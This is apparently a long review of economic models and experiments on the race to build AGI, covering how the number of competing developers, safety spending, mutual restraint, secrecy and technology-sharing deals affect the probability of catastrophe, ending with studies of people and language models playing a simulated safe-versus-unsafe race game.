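In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. When the number of firms is below the critical market size, the extra resources can also lower the probability of catastrophe because, as UChicago Harris explains, developers can spend more on safety alongside capability. Above that size, extra resources raise the probability.

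The likely reason is timing, which the simple race leaves out. If all firms receive more resources and at first spend everything extra on speed, AGI will arrive soon regardless of how fast any one firm goes. If AGI has positive expected value, each firm was spending on speed partly to bring it forward. A single firm now has little effect on the date, so it has less reason to do this and moves some of the new resources to safety. If AGI has negative expected value, firms were limiting their speed partly to avoid bringing it forward. They now have less reason to hold back, so they spend even more on speed.

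Limits on chips would thus reduce the probability of catastrophe in a crowded industry and could raise it in a concentrated one, although they would delay AGI in both. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. But nobody knows the critical size. In the simple race, it is three firms if a pool spent entirely on safety makes AI safe with probability 0.75, four if the probability is 0.8 and nine if it is 0.9. A regulator would have to estimate quite precisely how effective safety spending is to know whether the industry was above or below the critical size.

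Consolidation, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare in some versions of the model. Consolidation reverses the shift toward speed. A firm that can credibly commit to more safety leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A public developer, meaning a government-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed, gives society a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to take more care. Because it also adds one more developer, its effect depends on its priorities as well as on the number of developers.

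### A newcomer with its own computing power

Gan models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a share of its computing power into capability research and a fixed 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. A developer moving at full speed puts half of its computing power into research and gets through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe.

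Delay helps because developers keep learning about safety. In the baseline, each extra month of learning cuts all later danger by about 8%. But delay also means that developers spend longer with models that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. In the baseline, V is high when developers are going fast and falls as they slow down.

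A developer keeps slowing until V falls to what Gan calls the developer's hurdle. The hurdle for three tied developers can be found by supposing that one of them finishes a month earlier. Each month of head start multiplies that developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards being early. Gan sets κ to 0.075, so a one-month lead raises the developer's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%.

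A developer keeps a value B whether or not it wins, and the prize is worth another 3B. With a one-in-three chance of winning, the developer expects B from the prize, for a total of 2B. The extra 1.67 percentage points in its chance of winning are worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of that total. Getting everything a month earlier is worth another 0.25%, the monthly discount rate r. The gain from speed is therefore 2.75% a month.

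The month also reduces the industry's safety by V. Because each of the three developers accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, one developer's acceleration adds only V/3. A developer stops slowing when V/3 equals 2.75%, or when V is about 8.3%.

For N developers, let π be the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain. The condition V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

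If a rule sets the same research share for every developer, the hurdle is only r. The developers all finish together, so finishing earlier doesn't change who wins, and the industry takes the whole hazard into account.

| Who sets the pace | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
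| Three racing developers | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With N = 1, the formula reduces to r, so a sole developer would choose the same pace as the common rule. The second developer adds 47 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, the third adds 22, the fourth adds 6 and the fifth adds nothing. The fourth adds so little partly because developers keep 5% for safety, which caps research at 95%.

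The common rule has to cut research almost to zero because the industry's computing power doubles every six months. A developer that halves its research share, from 50% to 25%, finishes only about four months later. Reaching a result of 6% adds more than four years. If the rule may add at most 12 months, the best result is 47%, little better than in a race between two developers.

Even the 6% is not the best outcome for society. The common rule in the model maximises the developers' joint payoff, which leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefit customers get from better AI.

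### The contest and the hazard externality

The contest for the prize contributes 7.5 points of the 8.3% hurdle for three developers, so it seems to cause nearly all the damage. Discounting contributes 0.25 points. The remaining 0.5 comes from the hazard externality, because each developer ignores the two-thirds of the harm from its own speed that falls on the others.

But the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large. The share of the risk attributed to each force therefore depends on which one is removed first.

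Removing the contest first lowers the hurdle to 0.75% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Removing the externality as well lowers the probability to 6%, so the contest accounts for 63 points of the 69-point drop, or 91%. Removing the externality first lowers the hurdle only to 2.75% and the probability to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers the probability to 6%, so in this order the contest accounts for 27 points, or 39%. Gan reports both figures and their average, 65%.

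The average falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Removing either force alone cuts the risk by more than half in the baseline, so the higher average does not mean that a policy aimed at the prize could do almost everything, and the lower one does not mean that it would do little.

One developer acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of three adopts the research share of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

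The number of developers also affects how rivals respond when one developer slows slightly. Each rival's chance of winning rises, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow. With three or more developers, a rival's speed also affects its odds more than before, which is a reason to accelerate. Gan finds that with N developers, rivals slow if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times B and accelerate if it is less. With two developers, the rival always slows too. For rivals to slow, the prize has to be more than 3 times B with three developers, 8 times with four and 24 times with six. The commitments that work in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors might therefore backfire in a crowded field where the prize is modest.

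### How much the calibration decides

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members chose both figures by judgement. Gan also assumes that three racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and sets κ to the value that produces this share. Because the 75% risk with three developers is an input, the model provides no evidence for it. The model shows how the risk changes when only the number of developers changes.

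The fitting also explains why the contest appears to make up so much of the hurdle. At a research share of 50%, the value of a month is 8.3%. Discounting and the externality together account for 0.75%, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest because the model has no other term that could explain it. Making a head start less valuable can reduce the risk as much as removing a competitor. If κ were half as large, three developers would put 8% into research and face a 49% probability of catastrophe, slightly less than two developers face in the baseline.

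For some plausible inputs, no value of κ makes developers choose 50%. This happens if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, and the medians in the AI Futures Project's published forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. If the period is that short and κ keeps its baseline value, developers choose the 95% limit. No value of κ works either if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the externality and discounting would then push developers past 50% even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although Gan points out that the probability given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate.

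The model also depends on continued progress in safety research. Without any such progress, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous models. V would be negative, and developers would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Safety effort is fixed at 5%, which is a strong restriction. Developers' payoffs don't include revenue from customers, so a developer free to choose would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety. Gan instead tests higher fixed shares. If every developer must put 25% into safety, they raise research to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk is 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed.

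Developers also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. In the cases Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement. This trade-off differs from the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where every chip or researcher assigned to speed is one fewer for safety. In Gan's model, extra research uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers, and developers race harder because better safety research has made racing less dangerous.

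### When more rivals mean less haste

The table assumes that adding a developer doesn't add danger by itself. Four developers with a given research share produce the same total hazard as three with the same share, so each produces less of it. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the change in incentives, but a real newcomer would probably add most of its own hazard to the total.

In an alternative version, each developer's hazard stays the same however many others there are. The part of the danger that a developer takes into account no longer shrinks as rivals enter, so the hazard externality stops growing. A newcomer still gives each developer another rival to beat, but it also makes the prize a smaller part of what the industry could gain. Gan's formula for this version gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so each developer is less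 hurried in a field of four or five than in one of three.

Total risk still rises with the number of developers in every case Gan calculates, from one developer to five, because the danger added by having more developers outweighs the benefit of each developer's slower pace. This result is numerical, and Gan doesn't prove that it always holds.

In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn found a stronger version of the same effect. He models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but additional players make the competition less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium.

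These results make sense if the danger depends on the highest level of activity that anyone chooses. Players below that level can then move up to it without adding danger, so everyone matches the most active player. Going above that level does add danger, so whether a player does so depends on what it would gain. If chances of winning are proportional to activity, a player that raises its activity by 1% improves its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival, 0.22 against two and 0.19 against three. The danger it adds for itself is the same however many rivals it has, so it stops at a lower level when it has more of them.

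The simple race over a fixed pool uses the same rule for winning, but in that race more firms mean more speed. One difference is that each firm gets smaller as the fixed pool is divided among more firms. A smaller firm spends less on speed to begin with, so a given amount of extra speed is a larger proportional increase and changes its odds more. In the other race, players stay the same size as rivals are added. Adding developers can therefore have opposite effects on each one's haste, depending on whether the newcomers bring their own resources.

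### Publishing every finding at once

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. All of them would then share a single frontier, so nobody could get ahead and speed would no longer improve anyone's odds of winning. Each developer's research would raise the hazard of that shared frontier, which every developer bears in full, so there would be no externality either. The hurdle would fall to r, and the developers would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

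Publication reduces the share of computing power that developers put into research more than removing the contest does. Three developers with separate frontiers and no prize for speed still put in 0.33%, while publication lowers the average to 0.06%.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases would fall short. A delay before publication gives the developer a temporary head start. Developers can also keep some research private, which brings back a reason to hurry. And foreign rivals can read the same publications, which the model leaves out. Gan describes complete publication as a benchmark and doesn't claim that developers would publish everything without enforcement. Each developer would still gain by keeping its best discovery secret while reading everyone else's.

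Another difficulty is that the model ties the speed of the shared frontier to the average research share, so three developers that publish everything move no faster than one developer working alone at that share. In practice, three groups that read each other's results would probably avoid some dead ends and find things that none would have found alone. Publication could then speed up progress at any given level of effort, and the developers would have to cut their research further to compensate.

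The model also considers only the danger of AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended, not the danger of people misusing them. Publishing everything would give dangerous findings to anyone able to use them, including people with no stake in the AI industry's survival. The result is therefore a poor argument for releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run or alter. It better supports sharing findings within a closed group of developers, if they could verify that nobody was holding anything back.

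### What drives each result

In both 2026 models, total risk rises with the number of developers, at least in the cases Gan calculates, and a developer may race even though it would prefer everyone to slow down. More developers usually mean faster progress too, but in Gan's version with a fixed hazard for each developer, adding a fourth or fifth slows progress. Rules that bind all developers help in both models because they remove the fear of falling behind. In Gan's model a sole developer is much safer than two, but this depends on assuming that it cares about its own survival and that its only loss from waiting is the 0.25% monthly discount.

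The result of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors depends on their assumption that the pool of resources is fixed. That assumption fits a short period, when the supply of chips and experienced researchers can hardly grow and a newcomer has to take them from existing developers. Over several years, a newcomer can attract investment that would not otherwise have gone into AI, which enlarges the pool.

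Gan's steeply rising hurdle depends on each developer counting a smaller part of the danger as others enter. If newcomers bring their own danger instead, existing developers may not race any harder, and the main argument against newcomers is that they add separate sources of catastrophe. Gan's calculations also cover only developers that are level with each other, so they don't estimate the effect of a fourth developer entering a year behind the other three. Such a developer might add a new source of danger while barely changing the leaders' pace.

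## When rivals hold back without a regulator

In the models of splitting the industry, each developer chooses its pace once. Real developers can watch each other and react, so one might slow down because it expects the others to stay slow as long as it does. Whether this can last without a government or a contract depends partly on how many developers there are and how quickly each would notice another speeding up.

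### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, is about when two profit-maximising firms would, on their own, slow the development of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. It appeared in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for this kind of slowdown, which is known as pacing.

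Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard can grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

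A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that full-speed development adds 60 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth and that a rival's full-speed development subtracts 40. Suppose also that safety advances at half of full speed and that firms discount future profits at 25% a year. Profits then grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep level with the threshold.

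Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance only as fast as it does. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because during a long wait they would give up growth while their existing models remained dangerous. When one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up and the leader decides whether to wait.

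### Three levels of hazard

In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the firms in the example race together instead of pacing together, they gain 10 points of growth a year but take on the hazard. Both prefer the race if the hazard is below 10% a year. Lasting restraint then can't be an equilibrium, because either firm could speed up alone and do at least as well as if both were racing.

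When the hazard is between 10% and 30%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At 20%, pacing is worth 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing is worth 4 times, so both firms would rather pace. But if the firms are level and each expects the other to race, both will race, because a firm gains nothing by slowing down alone. Its rival would then set the frontier, and the danger would stay the same.

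When the hazard exceeds 30%, racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium, and only the pacing strategy remains one. A firm that is ahead adds 30 points to its growth by racing instead of pacing, whatever its rival does, but it can also lower the danger alone until the rival catches up. When the hazard is larger than the growth gain, the leader does better by holding back for a while.

A firm gains α from its own full-speed development and loses β from its rival's, and the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh compare the cutoffs with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the growing hazard does.

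The high-hazard result is less reassuring than it seems because it depends on requiring a firm's strategy to be sensible in every position, including when the firm is ahead. In a later version of the model, which uses the weaker test of Nash equilibrium, two firms that are level can keep racing at any hazard, since neither can reduce the danger alone.

The cutoffs are also high. In the example, both firms would race despite a 9% annual chance of disaster, because they stand to lose only their own profits. As Fudenberg and Koh note, restraint would be easier if firms counted some of the harm to society.

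Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe either. For some hazards in the intermediate range, including the 20% in the example, they can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. Both earn more this way than by pacing, because each is dominant some of the time, but the frontier spends time above the threshold. The threat of punishing defectors can support this arrangement just as it can support pacing.

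### Why faster safety research doesn't end the race

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms can grow faster while staying safe and so gain less by racing ahead of the threshold. This might suggest that nobody would race if safety advanced almost as fast as capabilities could.

This is wrong if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When safety advances at 90% of full speed, a year of racing takes the frontier a tenth of a year's progress beyond the threshold. At 99%, the distance is a hundredth, so the danger and the extra growth from a year of racing both fall to a tenth. Because they shrink together, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety gets to full speed. With the numbers above, it does so if the annual hazard rises by less than 3 percentage points for each year of full-speed progress above the threshold.

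The result depends on how the danger begins. If crossing the threshold immediately brings a fixed hazard, faster safety research would gradually eliminate the race, because a smaller step over the threshold brings less extra growth but is just as dangerous. The hazard above which racing stops being an equilibrium falls from 30% a year to 6% when safety advances at 90% of full speed, and to 0.6% at 99%.

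### Waiting for a rival and hiding from one

A leader that holds back gives up its lead. In return, it gets a safe period and, once the follower has caught up, joint pacing. The larger the lead, the longer the leader has to hold back alone and the more profit it loses. In the example, at a hazard of 20%, the leader waits if its rival is up to 21 months of full-speed work behind and races if the rival is further back.

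This is the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where a larger gap let the leader take more care. Here the leader earns money from being ahead, so it can more easily wait for a close follower than a distant one.

Evenly matched firms face a different problem if they can't see each other's newest models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a fixed lag. If the lag is eight months, a firm can race for that long before its rival sees anything. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the firm comes out four months ahead. The rival then races too, but it can't close the gap because both firms have the same top speed, so the firm that raced first keeps a leader's profits until a disaster happens.

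The figures below come from applying their formulas to the example with a constant hazard. The first column of months shows the longest lag at which level firms can sustain pacing. The second shows the largest lead, in months of full-speed work, at which a leader on the threshold will wait.

| Hazard a year | Longest lag | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | none | none |
| 11% | 4 months | 2 months |
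| 12% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 15% | 20 months | 10 months |
| 20% | 44 months | 21 months |
| 30% or more | any | any |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. At a hazard of 11%, a six-month lag would rule out pacing, even though both firms would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest making restraint last by having an outside evaluator work inside each company, which could shorten the lag. The lag could do more harm in practice than in their model, because a company can use a hidden AI system to speed up its own research.

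### What changes with more than two

The paper considers only two firms, so it can't show how restraint depends on the number of developers. Economists have a standard answer for tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, lists the number of competitors first among the relevant factors.

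Suppose n firms share a prize of 1 equally each period as long as they all hold back. A firm that defects takes the whole prize once, after which everyone competes so hard that nobody earns anything. The discount factor, δ, is the value a firm puts today on a dollar it will receive next period.

Holding back forever is worth 1/n + δ/n + δ²/n + … = 1/(n(1 − δ)).

Defecting is worth 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1.

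Holding back is at least as good if 1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1.

This means that δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The critical discount factor is therefore 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six. In a larger group, each firm gets a smaller share by cooperating but can still take the whole prize by defecting, so it has to care more about the future to keep cooperating.

A period here is the time a defector has before the others notice and respond. When each developer values next year's profits at 80% of this year's, two can sustain restraint if they would notice cheating within about 3.1 years. Three would have to notice it within about 1.8 years, and six within about 10 months. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to restraint when there are more developers, even if each one hides its work no better than before.

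Restraint is also harder to sustain when the market might end at any time. *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (Rao, 2015) shows this for competition on price. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that somebody wins the AI race for good. The yearly discount factor then falls from 0.8 to 0.56, and the time allowed for noticing a broken promise falls to about 14 months for two developers, 8 for three and 4 for six. Developers who believe the race is nearly over therefore have less reason to keep a promise.

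### Where the comparison with prices breaks down

The biggest difference is that a disaster would hurt the defector too. Suppose that defection leads, with probability q, to a disaster that destroys everyone's prize, including the defector's. Defecting is then worth 1 − q, and the critical discount factor becomes 1 − 1/(n(1 − q)). The shared danger lowers this factor for any number of firms, but it is still higher when there are more firms. If q is 30%, the factor drops to 0.29 for two firms, 0.52 for three and 0.76 for six. Two firms would hold back without caring about the future at all if q reached 50%, but six would do so only if q reached about 83%.

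It also makes punishment more dangerous. Firms that punish a price-cutter lose money for a while, but developers that punish a racer by racing may cause the disaster themselves, so others may doubt that they would carry out the threat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a threat to race forever after any defection is credible if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, which is 30% a year in the example. Above that level, the pacing strategy works without such a threat.

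Developers would still earn something while racing, so the punishment is weaker than a price war that leaves no profits. If each earned half of its cooperative share while racing, the critical discount factor would rise to 0.67 for two firms, 0.80 for three and 0.91 for six. But a developer that gets slightly ahead probably won't take every customer, so the temptation to race is smaller too.

A developer's capability also carries over from one period to the next. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, criticise repeated-game models of arms races for leaving out lasting stocks of weapons or knowledge. A shop that cut its prices last month can restore the earlier situation by raising them again, but a developer that trained in secret keeps what it learned even if it then slows down.

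Finally, developers may wrongly accuse each other of cheating. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance per year of being wrongly accused, and any such mistake sets off a permanent race. Two developers then have an 81% chance of getting through a year without such a mistake, and six have a 53% chance.

### Four are few and six are many

The discount factor affects whether firms keep to an arrangement once they have one. The economist Reinhard Selten (1973) studied whether they would join one. In *A simple model of imperfect competition*, he derived the effect of the number of firms from their incentives instead of assuming it, and he summarized the result in the subtitle, "where 4 are few and 6 are many". His firms first decide whether to bargain over a cartel, then agree on quotas, and finally choose how much to produce.

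A simplified calculation shows why the line falls around there. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and firms have no costs. If all n firms join, the cartel sells 1/2 at a price of 1/2, so each member earns 1/(4n). If one firm stays out while the others limit themselves to 1/2 in total, it does best by selling 1/4. The price falls to 1/4 and the outsider earns 1/16. With three firms, joining is more profitable, at 1/12. With four, joining and staying out are equally profitable. With six, staying out is more profitable because a member earns only 1/24.

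The outsider can rely on the other five to keep holding back, because each of them earns 1/40 in the smaller cartel and would earn only 1/49 if they dissolved it and everyone competed.

Such an outsider might not be able to benefit from a pact to pace AI development. If the danger depends only on the frontier, one developer racing ahead makes the other five's restraint useless for safety and gives them strong reason to race again. A developer deciding whether to join would then expect all six to race if it stayed out, so Selten's reason for expecting six to fail would no longer apply. If each developer adds danger of its own, as in one version of Gan's model, five cautious developers still make the world safer. They would probably continue to hold back without the sixth, which could stay out and benefit from their restraint. Selten's argument therefore applies best where incomplete restraint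 is still useful.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives a more pessimistic result for short races, using a model in which teams copy whichever strategies earn more. An unsafe team moves faster than a safe one but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. In a short race between two teams, if unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, both teams are better off with universal safety once the chance of a setback exceeds 33%, but unsafe behaviour still spreads if the chance is below 78%.

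Having more teams widens the range in which safety is better but recklessness spreads. Extending the two-team comparison to larger groups raises the range's upper end to about 88% for three teams and 95% for six. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Adding teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move doesn't change the outcome of a short race. Safe strategies do much better when the race is long and the rewards along the way matter more than the final prize.

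### Sharing technology in return for restraint

When one developer is ahead of another, they might agree that the one behind will stop its research if the leader shares some of its discoveries. Stafford and Trager analyse this bargain in a preliminary draft. In their model, two states do research that brings immediate benefits, sometimes causes accidents that harm both, and may at any point produce a transformative AI that ends the race. Under the bargain, only the leader does research, and each time it makes a discovery it gives the other state an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting without one, which can mean a race.

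When ordinary AI advances aren't worth much, the deal works if the gap is large enough, and a laggard that is far enough behind may give up even without a deal. When the advances are worth more, the laggard will do research however far behind it is. If the stakes of winning are also high, the deal sometimes works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the two states can make a deal only if they are exactly two discoveries apart. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to stop, and at three or more, the leader is too safe to share.

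Making defeat less harmful can prevent a deal. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing to a quarter in the same example, the laggard was willing to stop at any gap, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything. Measures that soften defeat, such as the windfall clause, could therefore weaken one of a leader's reasons to bargain, even if they make racing less reckless.

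A leader can sometimes get a laggard to hold back by sharing technology when offering cash would fail. If the leader pays the laggard to do nothing, the gap between them grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the cash. Sharing technology keeps the laggard able to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word.

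Some of these deals hold even when developers can hide their work. A laggard that could continue its research in secret may still prefer to stop if transformative AI is far off or accidents are damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will share new ones with the laggard at fixed intervals. But a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't distinguish that from cheating, so the deal may collapse even if the leader kept its word.

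Stafford and Trager compare the bargain with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Negotiators added that promise after states objected to the first draft, and several of those states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers. The comparison is imperfect, since some historians doubt that the United States saw the treaty as this kind of trade. Several studies also find that civilian assistance makes states more likely to pursue weapons, and AI developers would face a similar problem if the techniques they shared also helped a laggard build the systems it had promised not to build.

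### What near-parity does

When two developers are close, each can credibly threaten to resume training if the other breaks a pause, because it could still compete for first place. A company two years behind can also threaten to race, but the leader has little to fear from it. A leader also gives up less of an advantage if it lets a close rival catch up before both slow down.

But the same closeness can make a small defection decisive. A developer that secretly works at full speed for four months, while everyone else works at half speed, gains two months on them. A developer that started a year behind would still be well behind, and the others would have time to react, but one that started level would now lead. If small leads decide who wins, the others may have lost before they know that anyone cheated.

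Being closely matched helps developers hold back most when they can quickly see each other's internal progress and when a lead of a month or two is worth little. As the number of closely matched developers grows, each has a smaller share to lose by cheating, so the others need to notice the cheating sooner.

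## Evidence from experiments and from other fields

Each kind of evidence tests only part of the argument, because researchers have never been able to observe how a change in number alone affects closely matched developers who risk a shared catastrophe. Experiments have used races between two players and markets with two to five firms, but the players stand to lose only small sums. Scientists and banks have much more at stake, but a poor measurement of a protein doesn't endanger rival laboratories, and banks don't compete for a single prize.

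### Two people in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report one of the few direct tests of how people behave in an AI race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company with one rival. In every round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

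A race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later one, so it averages nine rounds. When it ends, the player who has taken more steps wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each player also earns 1 point in a round if both choose Safe, or 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

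A winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race but doesn't harm the others. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner that chose Unsafe half the time under a maximum of 60% has a 30% chance of a setback. A loser can't have one, however often it chose Unsafe.

The expected earnings in a nine-round race, in points, follow from these rules.

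| A player's choices | The rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single Unsafe round breaks a tie, giving the player the whole prize instead of half. It adds only 10 percentage points of risk, even under the 90% maximum. Players therefore benefit from a little recklessness but lose from constant recklessness, because a lead of half a step decides who wins. Armstrong and colleagues' model also assumes that a small lead decides the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this assumption makes close races look more dangerous than they are when luck also matters.

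Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered a plan to compare the 60% and 90% maximums, expecting people to choose more safely under the higher one. They found no difference. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The data rule out a strong response to the extra danger, but not a true difference of about six percentage points. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a gambling task before the race, didn't predict their choices either.

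The researchers recruited a third group, with a 10% maximum, after seeing these results. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

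The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after their planned comparisons had failed. They examined what came before Unsafe choices across 2,888 decisions by 338 people. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead went with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would choose it about 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind.

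This result is fragile. It is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis includes each person's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when that choice is left out. It also reverses for people who had just chosen Unsafe, who were slightly more likely to do so again when they were ahead. Averaged over all histories, position made almost no difference.

The average may still hide a real effect of being ahead. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so reckless players tend to end up in the lead, which makes leaders look less careful than being ahead would make them. To separate the effect of the lead from the recklessness of the players who gain it, an experimenter would have to give some players a head start at random, but Domingos and Han started every pair level.

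The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Some of this may not be imitation, because some pairs seem to have been more reckless than others throughout. When the researchers accounted for such differences between pairs, the odds ratio dropped to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

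For AI developers, the experiment gives moderate support to the idea that one company's haste leads its rival to hurry too, and weak support to the idea that a company takes more risks when it falls behind. The players could see each other's progress and accumulated risk after every round, which developers can't. The experiment also didn't test the effect of the number of developers, since every player had exactly one rival. And it left out the main reason to hold back in the models of shared catastrophe, because the loser had nothing to fear from the winner's setback.

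### Language models in the same race

Language models are cheap enough to run for thousands of rounds of a game, so researchers can use them to vary the number of players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game and extended it to groups of three, four and five. Domingos and Han co-wrote the August study.

A model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the race. The researchers tested for this by asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoff of a single round without error. But it correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and a choice's expected payoff 17% of the time.

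The model's choices also depended on irrelevant details. In one test the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told the model different stories about what the race was for. Some stories changed its behaviour when P was the safe option, in one case by 34 percentage points, but the same stories had no effect when Q was the safe option.

The comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven model endpoints (models as their providers serve them) in the main comparison with people. The test is therefore a reason to distrust such simulations in general, but it doesn't establish whether those seven could follow the race. More capable models may well follow it better.

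Each of the seven models played races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe under the 10% maximum and almost never under the 90% maximum, so it responded to danger much more sharply than people did.

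Only two small models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, played in the larger groups. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe and how much each player earns in a round if everyone makes the same choice.

| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| Points each if all choose Safe | 0.33 | 0 | −0.2 |
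| Points each if all choose Unsafe | 1.33 | 1 | 0.8 |

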